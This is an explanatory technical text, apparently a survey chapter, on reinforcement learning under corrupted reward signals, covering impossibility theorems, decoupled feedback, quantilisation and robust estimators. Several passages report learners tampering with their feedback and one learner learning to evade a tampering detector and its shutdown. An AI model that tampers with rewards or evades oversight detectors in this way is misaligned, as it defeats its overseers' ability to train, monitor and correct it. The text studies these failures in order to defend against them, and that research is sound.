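Making the task continue after the goal reduced the problem and in some cases solved it. If the robot returns to its starting point after going through the door, and later rewards still count, finishing no longer ends the praise. In the example, always moving forward earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, much more than the loop. Trainers could then teach learners that took the future into account. But when the learner updated mainly the states near its current position, generous praise caused problems again, even in tasks that continued.

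*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two explanations for why people reward in this way. A trainer might treat rewards as incentives that the learner will try to maximise, or as messages about which actions are right. In most simple tasks, both explanations predict the same feedback. Their predictions differ when a dog has to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. If every correct step earns a biscuit, a dog that reads the biscuits as messages learns the route, while a dog that wants as many biscuits as possible goes back along the path and walks it again.

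A trainer who thought in terms of incentives would avoid such loops, or remove them by giving less for the intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues looked for this in three sets of experiments with virtual dogs:

- People gave feedback on individual actions.
- People trained one dog that was programmed to improve over time, whatever they did.
- People trained learning algorithms, some of which maximised the rewards while others used them to infer the intended behaviour.

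In all three sets, people had a strong bias towards using rewards as messages. Two earlier experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, one on isolated actions and one on learning over time, had also suggested this bias.

The praise in these experiments correctly marks each step as right or wrong, so a learner can learn the intended behaviour by treating the praise as information about each step or by setting γ = 0. The praise is biased for a TD learner with a long horizon, because that learner adds it up as if it were the true reward.

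## Can a learner tell from its own data that the signal is misleading?

Suppose that the reports in the original two-state process average 1 in A and 0.2 in B. The true reward in B could be 0, with a sensor that reads 0.2 too high on average, or 0.2, with an unbiased sensor. If the reports vary in the same way in both cases, each sequence of states and reports has the same probability in both, so the learner can't tell the cases apart from its data. A test that raises an alarm in 90% of runs with the biased sensor also raises a false alarm in 90% of runs with the unbiased one.

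After enough visits, the learner has a nearly exact estimate of what the sensor in B reports on average, but it still cannot determine the true reward, which is not statistically identifiable from the data. The average TD error does not help, because it goes to zero with either sensor.

### A world and its mirror image

Everitt and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. In their model, each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function Cₛ, and the learner observes Cₛ(r(s)). When the sensor works, Cₛ(x) = x, but in the shower that short-circuits it, Cₛ(x) = 1 for every x. The observed rewards have no random noise, so all the difficulty comes from bias.

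The learner chooses its actions and knows which worlds are possible, but not which one it is in. A world consists of transition probabilities, true rewards and corruption functions. A policy's regret in a world is how much less true reward it collects over t steps than the best policy for that world. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all possible worlds.

For the theorem, the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for any policy, any starting state and any number of steps,

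worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

A policy here can be any rule for choosing actions from past observations, including any learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues call the result a No Free Lunch theorem, after earlier results showing that no method can do well on every possible problem.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which

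r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s) and C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x).

In the mirror world, the learner observes

C⁻ₛ(r⁻(s)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − r(s))) = Cₛ(r(s)),

which is exactly what it observes in the original. It therefore behaves in the same way in both. But the true rewards of each state add up to 1 across the two worlds, so a policy that earns G over t steps in one world earns t − G in the other.

The learner that picks A or B at each step might observe a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Either both sensors work, or both are reversed, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If the learner spends 80 of 100 steps in A, it earns 80 with working sensors and 20 with reversed ones. The best policy earns 100 in either case, so the regret is 20 or 80, respectively. Splitting the steps equally gives a regret of 50 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

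In general, let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in a world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of that. In the world where M − m is largest, M − m equals the largest regret that any policy can have, which completes the proof.

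Everitt and colleagues conclude that no learner can outperform a random one without further assumptions. This goes slightly beyond what the theorem proves. In the example, if three out of four actions led to A, a learner that picked actions at random would have a worst-case regret of 75, not 50.

### Is every corruption possible?

The theorem depends on the mirror world being possible. If all sensors work in one world, nearly all of them fail in its mirror image, and they fail in the same way, reporting 1 − x when the true reward is x. The theorem does not apply if the designer can rule this out. For example, if every sensor's error is less than 0.5, then A must be better than B when the reported reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a small limit on the errors, but rejected it because all their examples violate it. They also call their theorem unsurprising,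 since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between true and observed rewards.

Ruling out the mirror world still does not make a bias detectable. The two explanations for the reports of 0.2 in B differ only by a small error in one sensor, and a learner cannot tell from its data which is right. But A is better under both, so the learner can still choose correctly between A and B.

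A preference for simpler explanations may not rule out the mirror world, even if it seems contrived. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this problem for programs that infer what people want from how they act. A person who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to reach it. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs, one for the goal and one for the planning, so it is hardly more complex. The argument is partly informal, because an explanation's complexity depends on the language used to describe it.

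When a sensor is faulty, preferring simpler explanations can even lead a learner to the wrong one. For example, "showering is worth 1 and the sensor works" is shorter than the true explanation, "showering is worth 0 and the water short-circuits the sensor".

The same problem arises when an automatic checker rewards a language model's answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) assume that the checker accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. They give a monitor the complete training record, including all prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters, but no other information about correctness. This record has the same distribution whether all accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so the monitor detects errors no more often than it raises false alarms.

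A monitor cannot reliably find errors, even when errors are known to exist. For any accepted answer, some assignment of right and wrong answers fits the record and makes the monitor's verdict wrong at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without reducing the number of correct ones.

These results, too, treat every assignment that fits the checker's verdicts as possible. A programmer may be able to tell that an accepted answer is wrong by using knowledge of programming that is not in the training record. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which show whether particular accepted answers are correct and rule out every assignment inconsistent with the results.

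### Two wrong sensors are enough

Everitt and colleagues next asked what happens if most sensors work. They assumed that the reports from some states are known to be safe, and that at most q of the other, "risky" states are corrupt. They also made the task easy by assuming that the learner can reach any state from any other and stay there for any length of time, and that many states are good. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of these states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

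They studied two Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to each possible world and update it as reports arrive. One maximises the expected observed reward. The other treats the reports only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward, which seems much safer.

Both can fail almost completely. For any q of at least 2, Everitt and colleagues constructed a set of worlds that meets all these assumptions, but in which both learners have a worst-case regret per step of

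1 − 1/(number of risky states)

in the long run. With ten risky states, that is 0.9. For the learner that maximises true reward, the theorem requires that it ends up preferring a single state, which happens with almost any initial probabilities.

Suppose the ten states report 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, and the learner settles in the state that reports 1. In one possible world, that state is worth only 0.1, while the state that reports 0.1 is worth 1. Only those two sensors are wrong, but the learner gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. If it preferred the state that reports 0.7, that state's report would be wrong in another possible world. The safe states don't help, because in this construction they are worth only 0.1 and give no information about the others.

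This is again a worst-case result. A Bayesian learner does as well as possible on average if its initial probabilities match how often each kind of fault occurs. But it cannot learn those probabilities from reports that fit both worlds equally well.

False reports that occur at random also leave a permanent uncertainty. Suppose that at most one report in 100 is false, and a state reports 10 on 1% of visits and 0 on the rest. If all the 10s are false, the mean true reward is 0, but if they are all genuine, it is 0.1. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, proved a general limit of this kind. If genuine rewards have a standard deviation of up to σ and a fraction ε of the reports is false, then for any method there is a case where the error in the action values is at least a constant times

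σ√ε/(1 − γ)

with a probability of at least 1/4. In the example, σ is about 1 and √ε is 0.1, which matches the gap between the two explanations. Random noise with σ = 1 causes an uncertainty of 0.1 in the mean after 100 visits and keeps shrinking after that, but the uncertainty from false reports does not.

Maity and Mitra point out an exception in which the median of a state's reports is exactly the true reward after enough visits, provided that genuine reports have no noise and outnumber the false ones. The median does not help in the shower, where every report is false. A majority vote can show that the shower's sensor is wrong only if it includes reports from elsewhere.

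### Asking about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner receives reports about a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other reports to check against a sensor that always reads too high there. Everitt and colleagues proposed *decoupled* feedback, in which the learner can also receive reports about other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth.

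Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and at most one of the states A and B is corrupt. If an ordinary learner observes 1 in A and 0 in B, it can rule out only that both reports are wrong, so the true rewards could be 1 and 0, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. A learner with decoupled feedback receives reports about both states in each state. If the reports in both states give 1 for A and 0 for B, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

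In general, the learner can recover the true reward of every state if each state meets at least one of these conditions:

- The learner can receive reports about it from a state known to be safe.
- The learner can receive reports about it from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt.

The second condition works because at least q + 1 reports are then correct and agree, so they outnumber the false ones. Everitt and colleagues prove that some policy learns all the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps, and that the regret per step of the Bayesian learner that maximises true reward then goes to zero. Their bound on the number of steps is impractically large, at almost 10¹⁷ for a five-by-five grid with five actions, though a real learner would probably need far fewer.

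The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the learner is, not on which state the report describes. That fits a broken sensor but not the earlier rater who cannot see dirt under the rug, because that rater would overrate the room no matter where the robot was when it asked. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) makes a similar argument about scoring the same answer in several formats. A score in a second format can reveal an error that depends on the format, but not one that affects all the scores equally.

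Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a related method with neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor scores how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the learner can use γ = 0. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor to score the other.

Suppose that pushing a button adds 10 to the score the learner receives. The supervisor's real scores are 0 for pushing the button and 1 for working. A learner that asks about the action it takes sees 10 for pushing and 1 for working. If it instead draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, and both actions have a probability of one half in each draw, the extra 10 is added to half the scores for each action on average. The average scores are then 5 for pushing and 6 for working,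 so the difference between them is correct.

In the experiment, the learner collected apples in a simulated 3D world. Its feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, and the learner could push these blocks. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
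|---|---|---|
| Standard, with rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rewards that it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted learning with approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The supervisor was a network trained on true rewards, so the experiment does not test what happens when the supervisor is wrong. The proof assumes that the added corruption is the same for every question, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action raises the score only when the learner asks about that same action.

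They also trained a detector on labelled examples of tampering and penalised the learner whenever the detector fired. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate learner trained without it. But a learner trained against the detector learned to evade it, and tampered in 84% of episodes, including 46% in which it avoided triggering the detector's shutdown. A detector's accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work once a learner gains by evading it.

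### Choosing at random among good options

Without reports from elsewhere, a learner can still avoid relying on the single best-looking option. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed one such method, quantilisation, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). In the version that Everitt and colleagues studied, the learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

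Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and reports 1, while all the others report slightly less. A learner that maximises observed reward always goes to the corrupt state. Under the earlier assumption about easy tasks, a quantiliser with δ = 0.968 has at least 31 good states to choose from, so it picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time. The rest of the time it earns at least 0.968 per step, so its average true reward is at least about 0.94.

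With q corrupt states out of S, the same reasoning gives an average true reward of at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)S)).

A higher threshold raises the reward of the states on the list but makes the list shorter, so a corrupt state is a larger share of it. The best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/S), which limits the regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

Randomness helps because a maximiser seeks out the states whose sensors read too high, but it matters how the learner randomises. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. A learner that occasionally takes random actions mostly ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser that picks at random between the two states chooses the good one half the time.

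The test used a five-by-five grid with one corrupt tile, which reported a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last row shows the true reward a quantiliser would get if it were equally likely to settle on the corrupt tile or any one of the goal tiles.

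| Learner | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Random choice of qualifying tile | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent observed an average reward of about 0.92 but earned almost no true reward. The quantiliser did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because any run that settled on the corrupt tile stayed there.

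With two or four goals, the results are close to the simple calculation. With one goal they are lower and fall as δ rises, although the same two tiles qualify at all three thresholds. The regret bound does not apply to this grid, because most tiles are worth only 0.1. Quantilisation depends on the ratio of good options to corrupt ones. The designers chose the number of corrupt tiles, so the experiment cannot show whether good options outnumber corrupt ones in real tasks.

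Everitt and colleagues also define a version for tasks where the learner cannot stay in one state, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises another difficulty, choosing the threshold. Being more selective seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the method fails, possibly suddenly.

Later experiments support the idea that selecting too hard on a flawed score does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a score that was wrong only at the very top of its range. When a program generated n answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the true reward eventually fell as n grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots, and tests a remedy that, like quantilisation, spreads the choice over several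 high-scoring candidates.

### Corruption that stands out

If true rewards change gradually from one state to the next, a faulty sensor may give itself away. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the learner knows a distance d(x, y) between states that limits how much the true reward can change:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

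Suppose five states in a row, each a distance of 1 from the next, have true rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The middle sensor is faulty, so the reported rewards are 1, 2, 9, 4 and 5. The 9 breaks the limit with all four other reports, which break it only with the 9. The algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with the one that has the most conflicts, until no conflicts remain, so here it marks only the middle state.

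It then replaces the false report with the lowest reward consistent with the other places' rewards. The neighbour worth 4 is one step away, so the middle place must be worth at least 3, which happens to be its true reward. If some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, learning with these replacements leads to an optimal policy.

This can fail even when the true rewards are smooth. If the true rewards were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the sensors reported 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, there would be no conflicts, because the reversed rewards are just as smooth as the true ones. Mancuso and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every corrupt state conflicts with the correct reports more than any correct state conflicts with all the reports. A constant bias also breaks this assumption, because it leaves the differences between states unchanged.

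The distance must also be quite precise. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, a goal worth 0.9 can be next to an empty tile worth 0.1, so the distance must allow neighbours to differ by at least 0.8. The corrupt tile differs from an empty neighbour by 0.9, so a distance that allowed a difference of 0.9 would hide it.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two five-by-five grids in which the true rewards rose from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal. A few corrupt tiles reported 11 instead of 6. An ordinary learner went to one of these tiles and earned a true total of 48 per episode. With detection, the learner earned 64 in both grids, as much as one that saw the true rewards. However, it needed 1.8 times as many episodes in one grid and 2.1 times as many in the other. The guarantee did not apply to the second grid, because the best route had to cross a corrupt tile, but the method still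 worked there. In both grids, the designers chose a distance that made the corrupt tiles stand out.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) applies a related idea to people's preferences between options. It treats wrong judgements as rare outliers and proves that, if there are few enough, the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean data. This result would not cover a mistake that most raters share, because such a mistake would not be an outlier.

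Mancuso and colleagues suggest that future methods could learn the distance from data. But a learner that estimated it from the corrupt reports could treat the spikes as normal variation, so it would need at least some rewards already known to be correct.

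## What extra knowledge lets a learner correct the signal?

A learner that knows how its reward reports go wrong can correct much of the resulting error, even if it never finds out which reports were false. It might know how often a sensor misreads each reward, or only that false reports are rare.

### Undoing known error rates

Suppose the sensor in the original two-state process misreads a true 1 as a 0 on 10% of visits, and a true 0 as a 1 on 30%. The mean reports are then 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, and the estimates converge to 6.3 and 5.7 instead of 5.5 and 4.5.

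Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, correct this by replacing every report with a *surrogate reward* before the update. Let x be the number that the learner uses when the report is 1, and y the number it uses when the report is 0. To make the average equal the true reward in both states, x and y must satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.

The solution is x = 1.17 and y = −0.5, after rounding. Neither number is a possible reward, so every surrogate is wrong, but the errors average to zero in each state. The limits are therefore again 5.5 and 4.5.

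In general, with error rates e₀ for true 0s and e₁ for true 1s, the same two equations give

x = (1 − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁) and y = −e₀/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

When the true reward is 1, the average surrogate is

(1 − e₁)x + e₁y = [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) = 1,

because the expression in square brackets multiplies out to 1 − e₀ − e₁. When the true reward is 0, the average is e₀x + (1 − e₀)y, and the two terms cancel. If the misreadings are also independent of the past, the surrogates are conditionally unbiased and the usual convergence proofs apply. Wang and colleagues use the proof by Jaakkola and colleagues to show that Q-learning with surrogates converges to the correct action values.

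Misreadings at fixed rates do not change the ranking of policies in an endless task, so a learner that only has to choose between A and B doesn't need the correction. But the robot that can finish its job for a reward of 1, or carry on for 0 per step, does need it. With this sensor, finishing seems to be worth 0.9 and carrying on forever 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the robot never finishes. With surrogates, finishing is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0.

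With more than two reward levels, misreadings can reverse a ranking even in an endless task. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the sensor is perfect except that it reports a true 2 as 0 on 60% of visits. The mean report is then 0.8 for a true 2 but 1 for a true 1. Counting each report of 2 as 5 corrects this, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. In general, the error rates form a *confusion matrix* C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that reward level j is reported as level k. If R is the list of true reward levels, the surrogates are C⁻¹R.

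The method works whenever C has an inverse, even if most reports are wrong. A sensor that flips both 0s and 1s nine times out of ten still carries information, and a learner given these error rates counts a report of 1 as −0.125 and a report of 0 as 1.125. Known error rates rule out the mirror world, so the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply.

### What the correction costs

Surrogates vary more than the original reports. In the example, the two surrogates differ by 1.67 instead of 1, so the variance is 2.8 times as large. The surrogate variance is 0.25 in A and 0.58 in B, while the random next state adds only 0.2 to the variance of the TD error.

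The number of samples needed rises steeply as the sensor gets worse. For a learner with access to a simulator, Wang and colleagues' upper bound on this number contains the factor 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) equals 1 − e₀ − e₁, so the factor is 2.8 in the example but 100 if both error rates are 45%.

A learner can reduce this variance by mixing the surrogates with the original reports, but doing so adds bias. In the example, an equal mix would give limits of 5.9 and 5.1, halfway between the biased and correct values.

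### Where do the rates come from?

Designers rarely know the error rates in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. For each state and action, the learner takes the most common report as the true reward, then counts how often reports differ from it. After 100 visits to each state in the example, the vote almost certainly gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and the counts give error rates near 10% and 30%.

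Small mistakes in the rates matter when the horizon is long. If the learner estimates e₀ as 28% instead of 30%, the surrogates in B average 0.03 instead of 0, and the value estimates are 0.16 too high on average.

Majority voting also requires the true reward to be the same on every visit. Suppose the sensor in B is perfect, but B gives a reward of 1 on 30% of visits and 0 on the rest. The reports look identical to those from a state with a true reward of 0 and a faulty sensor, so the learner would treat the 1s as errors and remove genuine reward. Wang and colleagues restrict their estimation method to fixed rewards for this reason, although the surrogates also work for varying rewards if the error rates are known.

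### The experiments of 2020

In CartPole, a standard test, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step for at most 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. DQN kept the pole up for an average of 173 steps when 30% of the rewards were changed, but only 17 when 70% were. The mean reported reward had fallen from 0.4 to −0.4 per step, so dropping the pole early maximised the reported total. With surrogate rewards based on the known rates of change, the average rose to 186 steps.

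They also trained PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, on Atari games. These are the scores when 30% of the rewards were wrong:

| Game | Uncorrected rewards | Surrogates, known rates | Surrogates, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

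Wang and colleagues report that surrogate rewards with estimated error rates improved the average score by 80.8% over PPO trained on the uncorrected rewards, and by 84.6% when 10% of the rewards were wrong. The 80.8% figure compares total scores over the five games, and 70% of that gain came from Carnival. Phoenix did no better with estimated rates, and Seaquest did worse. Each setting had only three training runs. There were no scores with true rewards for these games, so it is unclear how much of the damage from wrong rewards remained.

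At a 70% error rate, using the known rates worked, as expected. But a majority vote should pick the wrong reward in almost every well-visited state, so the voting rule does not explain why the estimated rates did nearly as well as the known ones in Atari and slightly better with DQN in CartPole.

Later work tries to avoid estimating the matrix separately. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, train a neural network to predict the distribution of reports after each state, action and next state. The network can use what it learns in one state to interpret reports in similar ones. The method divides the reward range into intervals and assumes the most likely interval contains the true reward. If reports near 2.4 are the most common in a given situation and a report of 7.4 arrives, the method moves it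 down by five intervals of length 1, to 2.4.

One version of the method also infers the number of intervals during training. In tests with rewards randomly shifted between intervals, the new methods came within 5% of the best return in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. The method still relies on the most common report being near the truth.

### Error rates that differ between states

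If the rates vary by state, the learner needs a confusion matrix for each state. Wang and colleagues show that, with the right matrices, the surrogates remain unbiased and Q-learning still converges. The bound on the number of samples depends on the state whose matrix has the smallest determinant, so one very unreliable sensor can slow the whole process.

A single shared matrix leaves a bias when error rates differ between states. Suppose the learner uses the rates of 10% and 30% everywhere, but the sensor in B misreads half of all 0s. The surrogates in B then average 0.33, and the value estimates converge to 7.0 and 6.3, hardly better than the 7.2 and 6.8 they would reach with no correction.

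Estimating separate rates is also harder. If the sensor in B misreads nine out of ten 0s, the majority vote gives 1, and the learner estimates that B is worth 1 and that its sensor is right 90% of the time.

### The median of several means

Often nobody can describe the errors in such detail, but it may be reasonable to assume that at most a fraction ε of the reports are false. Even then, a single false report can shift an ordinary average by any amount.

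The *median-of-means* method divides the reports into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Suppose a state pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean reward is 1, and one of 20 reports is false:

| Group | Reports | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 0, 1,000 | 250.5 |
| 4 | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.5 |

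The ordinary average of all 20 reports is 50.9, but the median of the group means is 1. It would still be 1 if the false report were a billion. A false report changes only its own group's mean, so false reports cannot make the median arbitrarily large unless they appear in at least half of the groups.

Taking the median of the individual reports is simpler than taking the median of group means, but it doesn't estimate the mean when rewards are lopsided. If a state gives a reward of 10 on a tenth of visits and 0 on the rest, the mean is 1 but the median report is 0. Groups of 50 reports contain about five 10s each, so most group means are close to 1, and so is their median.

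The groups can't be too large, however, because most groups with many more than 1/ε reports will contain a false one. With about 1/ε reports per group, the mean of a clean group still varies by about σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the genuine rewards. More data allows more groups but not larger ones, which is roughly why the error bounds for such methods contain a σ√ε term that more data doesn't remove.

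### Robust-TD

Maity and Mitra built this idea into TD(0) with linear estimates in their 2025 paper on TD learning. TD(0) changes each weight by the step size times

feature × reward + feature × (γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)).

False reports can enter this update directly only through the first term. Robust-TD therefore replaces that term with a robust estimate of its long-run average:

1. For an initial period, the learner collects reports without changing its weights.
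2. At each later step, it goes back over the whole run and multiplies each past report by the feature of the state it came from. It does this separately for every feature.
3. It keeps only some of these products, far enough apart in time to be almost independent, and takes their median of means.
4. If the resulting list of estimates is implausibly large, it replaces the whole list with zeros.
5. It updates the weights using these estimates and the ordinary second term.

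The fourth step is needed because a median of means has a small probability of failing badly. To set the limit for "implausibly large", the learner has to know ε, bounds on the mean and variance of the genuine rewards, and the mixing time of the process.

In a table, the feature for A is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the products for A are 1 on half the steps and 0 on the others, and average 0.5 over the long run. The learner adds 0.5 times the step size to the estimate for A at every step, even while the process is in B. Over a long run, this has the same effect as adding the full reward only on visits to A.

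Maity and Mitra prove that after T steps the mean squared error of the weights is at most about

(τσ²/T + εσ₁²) × K/(ω²(1 − γ)²),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. K is the number of weights, τ the mixing time, and ω in a table is the share of steps spent in the rarest state. The number σ₁ is the largest of 1, the bound on the mean rewards and the standard deviation of the genuine ones. (The σ in the first term also covers the size of the initial and the correct weights.) The first term vanishes as T grows, and the second remains.

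Neither term in the Robust-TD bound depends on the size of the false reports, but the errors of plain TD(0) grow with it. In an earlier example, one false report of 200 in every thousand reports in B led to errors of 0.9 and 1.1. A false report of 200,000 would raise them to 900 and 1,100. In simulations with 100 states and γ = 0.5, Maity and Mitra added 100,000 to one reward in a thousand. With shrinking step sizes, TD(0) settled far from the correct weights. Robust-TD stayed close to them under the same kind of attack.

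Unlike TD(0), Robust-TD has to store past reports, and it can lose the rewards of rare states altogether. For ε = 0.001, the theorem requires groups of at most 83 products. A state that comes up once in 1,000 steps is missing from about 92% of such groups, so in the tabular case the median for that state is 0 whatever its true reward. The factor 1/ω² in the bound accounts for such failures.

### Some error remains for any method

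The permanent error that false reports cause in action values also affects state values, whatever the method. Maity and Mitra prove this with two single-state worlds, much like the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. Take ε = 0.01. In one world, the genuine reward is 10 on about a quarter of a percent of visits, and 0 otherwise. In the other world it is −10 equally rarely. An attacker can choose the false reports so that both worlds produce exactly the same mixture:

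| Report | Probability in both worlds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 99% |
| −10 | 0.5% |

The mean rewards are 0.025 and −0.025, so the values at γ = 0.9 are 0.25 and −0.25. The learner cannot tell which world it is in, so its best guess is 0, which is off by 0.25 in both. In general, the lower bound on the error has the same form as for action values, a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ again limits the standard deviation of genuine rewards. Halving this bound therefore requires cutting the rate of false reports to a quarter of its original value.

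### Corruption-tolerant Q-learning

Maity and Mitra's paper on corruption-tolerant Q-learning extends the approach to learners that choose actions. The learner keeps a separate record of reports for each state-action pair. It uses half of the record to set upper and lower cut-offs, then averages the reports in the other half that lie between them. It replaces implausible results with 0, as in Robust-TD. The Q-learning update then uses this trimmed mean in place of the latest report.

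The analysis assumes that each report is false with the same probability ε < 1/2, independently of everything else, while the attacker may choose the false number using the entire history. Genuine rewards need only a finite variance. The learner collects its data with a fixed policy that tries every action in every state. With high probability, the largest error in the action values after T steps is then at most about

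σ/(λ^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(5/2) √T) + σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)),

where λ is the share of steps spent on the rarest pair and σ here bounds both the mean rewards and their standard deviation. The first term shrinks at the same rate in T as for ordinary Q-learning without false reports. A single run of dependent states adds a factor for the mixing time.

One version of the algorithm needs no advance knowledge of the rewards' mean or variance. Its limit for implausible results grows with time and eventually exceeds any fixed bound. The algorithm still needs λ and an upper bound on ε.

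Maity and Mitra ran one experiment in CliffWalking, where the learner crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100, and the best route totals −13. The attacker replaced 10% to 30% of the penalties for falling with rewards of up to 100,000. If 30% of falls are reported as +1,000, the average reported reward for a fall is +230. The rewards recorded in training could therefore rise while the behaviour got worse, so Maity and Mitra tested the learned policies separately with correct rewards. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors in this and three other environments, while the robust versions stayed close to the correct values.

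Because of the λ in the second term, false reports seemed to do far more harm when some pairs are rare, but the lower bound contains no such factor. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) showed that a better algorithm avoids this factor. Its learner collects a long batch of reports and then updates all the action values at once, so each update has less noise. If the rarest pair comes up once in 1,000 steps, the permanent part of the bound is 1,000 times smaller.

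The same paper shows that a learner that knows the range of genuine rewards can clip all reports to that range, which makes its permanent error in the mean proportional to ε times the width of the range instead of σ√ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the error is 0.001 instead of 0.016, ignoring constants. But if the range is very wide compared with σ, trimming gives the better bound.

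### What if the outlier is real?

A rule that down-weights outliers can also down-weight a genuine reward that is large and rare. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1,000 once in 10,000 visits and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.1. With ε = 0.001, about 99% of groups of 83 reports don't contain the large reward, and the median of means is 0. A trimmed mean would also be 0. Without false reports, plain TD with shrinking step sizes would eventually learn the correct value.

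The assumption about the variance limits this loss but does not prevent it. If an event has probability p and the rewards have standard deviation σ, removing the event can change the mean by at most about σ√p. If the event is rarer than false reports (p < ε), the loss is less than σ√ε, which the error bounds already allow for. In the example, σ is about 10 and √p is 0.01, so the limit is 0.1, which is the reward the learner misses.

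This is reassuring only if σ is small. A designer who has never seen a win might assume σ = 1 and expect an error of about 0.03. The designer can't check that assumption from the reports, because an occasional 1,000 could be either a win or a fault. The version of Q-learning that needs no bound on the variance has the same problem, because its error still depends on σ.

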